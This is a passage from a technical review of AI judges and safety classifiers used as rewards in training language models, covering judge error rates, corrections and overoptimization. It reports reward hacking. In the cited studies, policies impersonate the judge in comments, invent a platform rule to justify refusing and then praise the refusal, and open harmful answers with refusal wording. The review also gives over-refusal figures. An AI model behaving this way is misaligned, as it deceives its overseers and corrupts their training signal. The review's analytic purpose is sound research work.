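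Smaller policy-reading judges vary widely in accuracy. DynaGuard-8B almost never found the right set of rules, even one at a time. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains models to check AI agents' behaviour against user-written policies. It reports that its 4-billion-parameter version gave the right overall verdict 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. A judge that accepts a policy won't necessarily follow it well.

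### Cost and other limits

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about each item takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. Judging one rule at a time would multiply the computing needed, since a policy with 29 rules needs 29 verdicts for every response.

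To save computing power, OpenAI often has a small classifier pick out content on sensitive subjects and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. A developer could do the same during training, but any harmful response that the classifier missed would never reach the better judge.

The written reasoning is useful for finding mistakes, although OpenAI warns that it can contain made-up content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. The models can also be vulnerable to instructions in the text they read. In a chat test where a user tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. A response being judged could contain similar instructions, though OpenAI didn't test that.

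A dedicated guard classifier is probably the best value for a developer with stable rules and plenty of good labels. A policy-reading model suits rules that change often, provided the developer splits them into short questions. A helpful-only judge makes most sense for a large developer that already has one and needs verdicts on the most dangerous material.

| Type of judge | Willingness to engage | Flexibility | Cost | Known errors |
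| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | High, with no refusal training | Accepts principles and examples in its prompt | Low per verdict if it only chooses a letter | Weaker written reasoning; its reading of "harmful" comes from its pretraining data |
| Helpful-only model | High, though some still refuse | Can apply detailed rules; little evidence on unusual policies | Hard to obtain, and needs strict security | Overstated criticism; may accept false claims or keep the original model's biases |
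| Safety-trained general model | Ranges from almost always answering to refusing most unsafe material | Adjusts its strictness, but resists new definitions of harm | High for the largest models | Substitutes its own policy; can favour apologetic wording |
| Guard classifier with fixed categories | High | Needs retraining when the policy changes | Low to run, but needs thousands of labels | Misses disguised harm; can mistake refusal wording for safety |
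| Policy-reading model | High in the one independent test | Accepts a new policy in its prompt | Moderate to high, because it reasons about each item | Loses track of exceptions in long policies |

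## Testing and correcting a judge before training

Published error rates poorly predict how a judge will do in training, because researchers measured them on other models' responses. A developer can instead measure the judge's errors on their own policy's responses, starting with the checks that take the least effort. For example, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) first dropped judges whose output a script couldn't read, then those whose verdicts were too often wrong, and then those that became unreliable when the prompt changed.

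### Labelling the policy's own responses

The most important check compares the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on responses that the policy wrote. Synthetic responses, such as the 518 that Mu and colleagues labelled, are easier to collect, but a judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. The paper scored each judge with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is not clearly better than guessing.

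The sample should include several responses to each prompt, because a policy may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying on 5.1% of harmful prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random.

When harmful responses are rare, estimating how many a judge misses takes many human labels. In the earlier example, the judge flags 670 of 10,000 responses and passes 9,330. Suppose people label a random 200 of the flagged responses and find 54 harmful ones, then label a random 1,000 of the passed responses and find 2. Scaled up, that makes about 181 caught harms and 19 missed ones, so recall is about 91%. But with only two misses in the sample, the true number of missed harms could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 67, which puts recall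 between 73% and 99%.

### Error rates by topic and language

A judge can also be much better on one subject than another. On maths questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.40 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5's, well above its scores on biology. A developer who pooled the results from the two subjects would have missed how weak the judge was on biology.

Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each topic and language takes many more labels. If a judge catches 18 of 20 harmful responses on one topic, the margin of error on its recall is about 13 points. With 100 harmful responses, the margin falls to about 6 points, but covering five topics in three languages would then take 1,500 harmful responses. A fairly safe policy may not produce that many. The developer can get more by using red-team prompts or an earlier, less safe version of the policy, though those responses will be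 less like the ones in training. It probably makes sense to start with the topics where missing a harmful response would be worst.

### Running the judge more than once

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested whether a judge at temperature 0 always gives the same verdict, as many developers assume, using an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature, so the provider silently used its default of 1. On responses near the border between pass and fail, identical runs disagreed up to about half the time.

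Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these flips but didn't eliminate them. The study used 690 calls to judges from two providers, under five sampling settings. Even when a judge had to choose its most likely next token every time, one or two of the seven items still received different verdicts on different runs. All seven items were borderline, so this isn't a general flip rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also no longer support setting the temperature to 0.

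Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found flips at temperature 0, and attributed them partly to randomness in the software that runs the model. This randomness has such a small effect that it can change a verdict only when the judge assigns the two possible verdicts almost equal probability, so a flip may mean that the two responses are about equally safe. Such a flip reverses a hard label but barely changes a soft one.

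Numerical scores also vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. Scores for the same response varied about 14 times more at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. The average of the five scores ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, but a reward usually comes from one run, so it would include all of that noise.

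### Changing the wording and format

The next check is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether the verdict changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that automates this. A language model rewrites each response in several ways, and people can accept, edit or reject the rewrites. Some rewrites keep the meaning and change only the layout, wording or length. Another type reverses the correct verdict, for example by making a safe response break the rules, so a reliable judge should change its verdict. The tool also submits unchanged copies to measure how consistently the judge rates the same response.

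The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on HarmBench and on FORTRESS, a set of prompts about threats to national security and public safety. The table shows how often their verdicts matched the expected label, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (repeated runs) | 68% | 83% |
| Layout, three versions | 50–62% | 73–83% |
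| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues call the judges robust on these two benchmarks. That seems generous, because when the rewrite reversed the correct answer on FORTRESS, the judges scored only 50%, the same as guessing on a yes-or-no verdict. However, each benchmark supplied at most 16 items, so one item can move a judge's score by 6 points or more, which makes the test's design more useful than its results.

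The scores also mix errors caused by layout and wording with errors the judge already made on the original, because the tool compares each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's verdict on the original. A judge that gets the original wrong will therefore fail every rewrite that preserves the meaning, even if layout and wording have no effect on its verdicts. A developer can separate the two by measuring the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite and subtracting the share that change when the judge runs again on the same text.

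The direction of the changes also matters. If a new style flips 20 of 200 verdicts, ten each way, the policy gains little from using it. But if 19 of the 20 flip from harmful to harmless, the policy can raise its reward by adopting the style. Eiras and colleagues found that story-like wording can shift verdicts in this direction.

When judging records of AI agents' actions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations that the team had inserted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records that the team had corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores often contradicted its written reasoning in early runs. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since Llama 4 Maverick cost the least and had the highest average on both safety benchmarks.

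### Correcting a measured harm rate

Once a developer knows the judge's error rates, they can correct its estimate of how often the policy is harmful. The correction uses recall, which statisticians also call sensitivity, and specificity, the share of harmless responses that the judge passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways a response can end up with a flag:

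flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. In the example above, the judge flags 6.7% of responses. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. The raw figure is more than three times the true rate.

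Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human labels. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to those from the human votes. But the corrected estimates were imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

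Precision is a bigger problem when harm is rare, because a small error in the measured specificity is large compared with the true rate. Suppose people labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses to get the error rates in the example. By the paper's formula, the margin of error on the 2% estimate is about 5 points, so the true rate could be from 0 to 7%. Labelling about ten harmless responses for every harmful one, with the same total of 200, only narrows the margin to nearly 4 points.

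With human labels on 2,000 randomly chosen responses, the margin of error falls to about 1.3 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and counting the harmful responses among those 2,000 labels gives a smaller margin of about 0.6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone were more precise than the corrected verdicts of any judge they tested. At a harm rate of 2%, their formula implies that a judge would have to be right about 98% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses to beat human labels alone. The correction is therefore most useful when a developer can reuse old labels to measure a new version of the policy.

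### Why the correction can't fix a single reward

The same formula can't correct individual verdicts during training. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the formula turns every flag into (1 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 1.12 and every pass into (0 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = −0.06. These values average 0.02 over the 10,000 responses, which is the right harm rate. But the 490 false alarms get the same 1.12 as the 180 caught harms, so training would still penalize all 670 equally.

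False alarms do the most damage when they follow a pattern. If the judge flags every careful answer about medication, every such answer gets the full penalty, however the rewards are scaled. The formula uses only two error rates, so it treats a flagged careful answer the same as a flagged dangerous one.

### When the labelled set goes out of date

Lee, Zeng and colleagues' method allows the share of harmful responses to change but assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, and training can change those too. Suppose the policy in the example starts phrasing harmful answers in a way that the judge often misses, so that sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while the true harm rate rises from 2% to 3%. The judge now flags 6.65% of responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives a harm rate of 1.9%, so the policy appears slightly safer even though its true harm rate has risen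 by half.

Fiedler found a real case of this kind. On the biology questions, using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. In simulations with a weak judge, when the judge's error rates differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before reusing labels, which cancels some of the saving. A developer would therefore need to label fresh responses from each important version of the policy.

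### Turning flagged responses into training pairs

Another approach is to give the judge an easier task. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) used GPT-4 to identify harmful responses instead of comparing similar ones. They ran the policy on 14,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, removed responses that contained refusal phrases, and had GPT-4 decide whether each remaining response was harmful. The policy then rewrote the harmful ones to be harmless. The researchers automatically ranked each rewrite above its original, without having a judge compare them, which produced about 1,000 training pairs.

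The researchers tested the policy on 6,500 prompts about minority groups that were designed to provoke toxic text. Before reinforcement learning, 1.84% of its responses were toxic. The lowest rate during training was 0.31% (about 20 responses) with the new pairs and 0.61% (about 40) without them. A separate classifier measured toxicity, so the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgments of harm. Adding the new pairs slightly reduced the policy's average score on tests of knowledge, maths and coding.

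GPT-4's judgements of harm were about 88% accurate in a human check, but its errors still affect the data. When it misses a harmful response, the policy gets no pair that would teach it to avoid that response. When it flags a harmless one, the policy learns to prefer a more cautious rewrite to a good answer. The search for refusal phrases can also discard responses that apologise and then comply, which are among the hardest for judges to assess.

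*Curriculum-RLAIF* also uses some pairs whose labels are known from how the responses were written. The paper found that an AI judge was less accurate on pairs that people found hard to compare. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately good and bad responses. They trained the preference model on these easy pairs first and on ordinary pairs labelled by a judge last. With Gemma 2B as the policy, the trained model beat the original on harmlessness 92% of the time, compared with 83% for conventional RLAIF. GPT-4o picked the winners, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

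### Training a judge on many rubrics

A developer with enough labelled data can also try to correct the judge's faults by training it. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) argue in *Reliable to Expressive* that a judge trained on a single rubric learns surface signals, such as polite wording and stock refusals, instead of the criteria. They therefore vary the rubric. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric to fit each of a set of examples that people had already labelled safe or unsafe. They then used a second prompt to apply each rubric to its example and discarded any rubric that led to the wrong label, which left about 27,000 examples.

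These generated rubrics are noisier than ones written by people, so the judge, based on Gemma 3 12B, was trained only on human-written rubrics for its first two passes through the data. The share of generated rubrics then rose by 10 percentage points per pass, reaching 80% on the tenth. The team tested the judge on 520 labelled responses about financial crime and similar risks, using three differently worded rubrics.

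| Judge | Accuracy across the three rubrics | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 85.2–91.4% | 6.2 points |
| Human-written rubrics only | 91.7–93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Both kinds mixed from the start | 89.2–92.8% | 3.6 points |
| Generated rubrics added gradually | 94.1–94.9% | 0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 92.2–94.6% | 2.4 points |

In one test case, a user asked for a script to flood a bank customer with login requests until the customer approved one by mistake. The response began with a warning and then gave nearly complete code. All four general-purpose models in the comparison labeled the response safe, but the new judge labeled it unsafe.

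That is encouraging, but the evidence that the judge relies less on surface cues is weak. Lim and colleagues chose their examples of this from cases the judge got right, and they didn't test it on responses rewritten to mislead it. The difference between a range of 1.4 points and one of 0.8 is only three or four responses, and the main results come from a single training run. The correct labels were also the same under all three rubrics, so a judge that ignored the rubric completely would have had a range of zero. The test therefore can't show that this judge would follow a rubric that changed the right answer.

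### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that accepts a cheap judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is high enough. Other cases go to a stronger judge, and the system gives no verdict if even the strongest judge's confidence is too low. The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the cases it decides.

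To set the confidence threshold, the developer runs the judge on a few hundred pairs with human labels. They start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge's verdicts above it disagree with the human labels. The observed rate could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound, the highest true disagreement rate reasonably compatible with the count. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target disagreement rate. The following invented example uses a target of at most 10% and accepts a 10% chance that luck makes the bound too low.

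| Confidence threshold | Verdicts above it | Disagreements with people | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 150 | 6 (4.0%) | 7% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 17 (6.8%) | 9% |
| 0.85 | 320 | 27 (8.4%) | 11% |

The developer would choose 0.90, because at 0.85 the true disagreement rate might be 10% or higher even though the observed rate is still below 10%. With several judges, the developer divides the allowed chance of being misled by an unlucky sample among them, and sets each judge's threshold using only the cases that weaker judges passed on to it.

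The bound makes a large difference. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85% agreement, three judges used in sequence with the bound met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and relied on the observed agreement rate without a bound, they met the target in only 54% of trials. The three-judge system decided 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 handled fewer than a fifth of those.

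The judges' stated confidence, even GPT-4's, was too high to be very useful here. Jung and colleagues instead prompted each judge several times, using examples of a different annotator's choices each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy. Without this method, the guarantee would still hold, but the judges would decide fewer cases.

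The guarantee depends on the labelled pairs being a random sample of the pairs the judge will see later. The researchers tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on some chatbots' responses and applying them to responses from other chatbots. The system still met its targets in at least 90% of trials. During training, a policy's responses could drift much further from the labelled sample, particularly towards responses that the judge gets wrong with high confidence. The data also consisted of chats and summaries, not harmful requests.

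The guarantee also doesn't apply to each topic separately. If 8% of the decided pairs concern weapons and the judge gets all of them wrong, overall agreement can still be 92%. On Chatbot Arena, people also disagreed more about the undecided pairs, so dropping them may be reasonable there. In harm data, undecided pairs could cluster on a sensitive topic, and dropping them would then distort the training set just as dropping refused pairs does.

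Confident mistakes never reach a stronger judge that reviews only uncertain verdicts. Sending it those mistakes might not help much, since two leading models in *Jev-as-a-Reward* missed most of another judge's confident mistakes. People also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

### Why more votes add little

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had each answered. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

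effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

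These questions were not about harm, but the results for safety judges look similar. On agents' records, Dev and colleagues' best panel of three was no more accurate than the best single judge, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often failed on the same responses. A panel can still help find cases that people should review, because its members disagree most on difficult ones. But Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9% of the cases where they all agreed, and a developer who reviewed only the disagreements would miss those errors.

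## How judge errors change while the policy trains

A judge's test results go out of date because training moves the policy's responses towards whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful responses written as plain instructions and 40% of those written as stories. If training raises the proportion of harmful responses written as stories from one in 20 to half, the overall miss rate rises from 6.75% to 22.5%, although the judge hasn't changed.

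### When a higher reward stops meaning a better policy

Past some point, raising the measured reward can make the real result worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they trained smaller reward models on labels from a large one. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores for the same policies rose and then fell.

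In reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted this curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak score is about 1.8, at d = 4.5. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak score is about 3.1, at d = 10.3. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies could train for longer before getting worse.

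In these experiments, penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model didn't raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers later found the same rise and fall when they trained policies directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

### Accurate judges are usually harder to exploit

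Most recent experiments on prompted judges use maths, because researchers can check every answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a policy with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps. AUROC measures how well the judge separated right from wrong answers before training.

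| Judge | AUROC | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge accepted more answers during training, but none of the policies was more accurate at the end. The wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, the policy worked out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUROC tended to eventually accept fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −0.69). The relationship is uncertain with so few combinations, and the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed widely.

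Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on medical questions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger judges on 83% of rubric criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. Among criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The gap between the two judges on this measure was much larger than the nine-point gap in agreement before training.

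*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a weaker judge failed sooner, when Google DeepMind trained a Gemini policy on harder maths. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its responses contained them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The problem appeared sooner when the judge compared pairs of solutions instead of scoring them one at a time.

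Training a second role to criticize each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But without a word limit, the critic could exploit the judge too, winning almost every time by writing long criticisms.

### Why an accuracy figure can still mislead

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more (alpha 0.88) than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (alpha 0.86). But gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to policies trained with the larger judge and high scores to those trained with the smaller one.

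At least one policy earned a high score it didn't deserve. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a Llama 3.1 8B policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. This fooled gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to target the trick. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. A developer who used GPT-4.1 as a stronger judge to check this policy would have concluded that training had gone well.

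Whether a judge errs by being too lenient or too strict also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with deliberately damaged checkers while an exact checker scored the same responses. Training with two checkers that were too lenient lowered the true reward.

### Which error the policy finds first

Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

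A policy can't learn to exploit an error it never triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × rate of the pattern × rate of wrong acceptance

Researchers taught a small maths policy to sometimes write worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". In the main experiments, the policy exploited a judge in 12 runs. The first worthless answer to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted the single bracket on 63% of problems, while its base model was 93.3% accurate and accepted it on 13%. On hard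 problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, partly because of how GRPO scales rewards. In a group of eight answers with yes/no rewards, an accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% and only 0.7 if it accepts 64%, so GRPO most strongly reinforces a trick that fools the judge on problems where honest answers rarely succeed.

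In safety training, the policy can usually earn a high reward without exploiting the judge's errors, because it can refuse. If refusals nearly always pass, a harmful response that passes 36% of the time scores below average, and training discourages it. A harmful response gains an advantage only if the reward also counts helpfulness on harmful prompts, as Yuan and colleagues' reward does by multiplying helpfulness and safety. The maths results therefore probably overstate the risk for a reward based on safety alone.

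### A safety judge that returns only a probability

*Jev-as-a-Reward* tests this on harm. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe, is a decision model, which reads a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that ordinary language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev on the same rubric questions and often did no better.

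In the safety study, Jev gave the probability p that a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. Its confidence was the larger of p and 1 − p. The researchers set a confidence threshold of 0.93, so Jev confidently passed a response when p was at most about 0.07 and confidently flagged it when p was at least 0.93. A developer can send everything in between to a second judge, as in Jung and colleagues' system. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passes, called confident misses, would not reach the second judge.

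The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight responses to each prompt. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general. The runs used different rewards on the harmful prompts.

| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | 1 − p |
| Yes/no | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Probability with helpfulness | 1 − p |
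| Probability with a second judge | 1 − p if Jev is confident, otherwise GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict |
| Second judge only | GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdict |
| WildGuard | 1 − p, with p from WildGuard instead of Jev |

Every condition penalized refusals on the other prompts. The third condition also rewarded helpfulness, but only on those prompts, so a harmful answer could never earn that reward.

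### Four stages of validation

- Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and the threshold. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses.
- Offline, the developer runs the judge on a larger set of human-labelled responses to find out which way it errs.
- During training, two reference judges that play no part in the reward score the policy's responses, and the developer tracks how much harm the training judge confidently passes.
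- At the end, people label a sample of responses, including many that the judge passed.

In the offline stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three expected if the two judges' errors were independent. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut the share of harmful responses it confidently passed to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the second judge.

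### Two measures that can move in opposite directions

The study tracks confident misses in two ways. The first is their share of all harmful responses, and the second is their share of all responses to harmful prompts:

gate-pass rate = confident misses / harmful responses

passed-harm rate = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

The second equals the first multiplied by the policy's harm rate, so it can fall while the first rises. This happened in the main Llama run with the probability reward. This table scales that run's figures to 10,000 responses to harmful prompts, using Qwen3Guard's labels to determine which responses were harmful.

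| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 |
| Flagged by Jev, or uncertain | 882 | 246 |
| Confidently passed by Jev | 148 | 54 |
| Gate-pass rate | 14% | 18% |
| Passed-harm rate | 1.48% | 0.54% |

Training removed 72% of the harm that Jev caught or was unsure about, and 64% of the harm that it confidently passed. Because the second kind fell less, the gate-pass rate (the share of harmful outputs that Jev confidently passed) rose from 14% to 18%. A developer who looked only at that rate would wrongly think the policy was learning to get past the judge. The rise could be chance, but in the second run with the same settings the rate rose from 12.5% to 32.1%, which chance can't easily explain.

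The study calls this pattern "concentration". If the passed-harm rate rises significantly, the study calls the pattern "escape", and the judge or the form of the reward has failed the test.

### Probability rewards did better than yes/no rewards

The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven of them. In the two runs that used Jev's yes/no answers instead, it rose significantly, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. In the second of these, the policy's overall harm rate fell by about a third while the harm that Jev confidently passed nearly doubled.

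Training Llama with the yes/no rewards cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 28.7% to about 16% or 17%. That looks like progress, so HarmBench would not have revealed the problem.

The way GRPO scales rewards may explain this, although the study doesn't test it. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals in a group of eight a 0.01 probability of being harmful, and gives the eighth response, a harmful answer, 0.05. With yes/no rewards, all eight earn 1, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With probability rewards, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful answer earns 0.95. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, which turns this gap into an advantage of about −2.5 for the harmful answer. The probability reward therefore discourages the harmful answer even though Jev passes it. On harmful prompts in the Llama runs, 92% of groups had eight identical rewards under the yes/no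 reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward.

This agrees with the case for soft labels in comparisons, but the evidence is narrow. The researchers tried the yes/no version of Jev only on Llama. With GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts, the passed-harm rate also rose on Llama, though not significantly, and fell on Qwen. In a later breakdown, the increase under Jev's yes/no reward was significant only on health prompts, and the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, didn't confirm that finding.

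### Harmful answers that begin with a refusal

The WildGuard runs come closest to showing a policy learning to disguise harm. The passed-harm rate hardly changed under Qwen3Guard's labels, but under gpt-oss-120b's labels it rose in both runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses that account for this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

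Feng and colleagues exposed the same weakness by adding refusal sentences to harmful text, but here nobody added them. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only reference would have missed the change. However, people didn't check these responses, and the other run's increase could be due to chance.

### Safety, helpfulness and refusals

The probability reward with a helpfulness term gave the best overall results on Llama. HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in the other. On ordinary instructions, gpt-oss-120b rated the trained policy's answers above the original's 59% and 53% of the time, compared with only 23% and 34% without the helpfulness term.

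Over-refusal remained a problem after training with the probability reward and the helpfulness term. The table shows the resulting refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Policy | Before training | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% | 42.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.9% | 70.2% | 26.6% |

These runs differed only in their random seed. A developer who trained Qwen only once could have ended up with a moderately cautious model or one that refused most borderline requests.

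Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini didn't clearly improve safety. GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine uncertain responses that people judged harmful, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3% in the two runs that used GPT-4o-mini this way, both without the helpfulness term.

### What the human audit found

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The annotators judged only eight of those 60 harmful. By the study's estimate, its reference judges overstated the rate of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The trends may still be right, but a figure such as 0.54% is probably too high.

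In total, people labelled ten of the confidently passed responses harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on rubric questions, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time.

But it isn't clear that all ten responses were harmful. The annotators' kappa was only 0.21, and they never agreed that a confident miss was harmful. When they disagreed, the study used one designated annotator's label. So the frontier judges may have missed nine harmful responses, or they may have agreed with the annotator who saw no harm. Ten disputed cases aren't enough to tell which, but they suggest that much of what Jev confidently passes by the end of training is borderline.

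### How far the results carry

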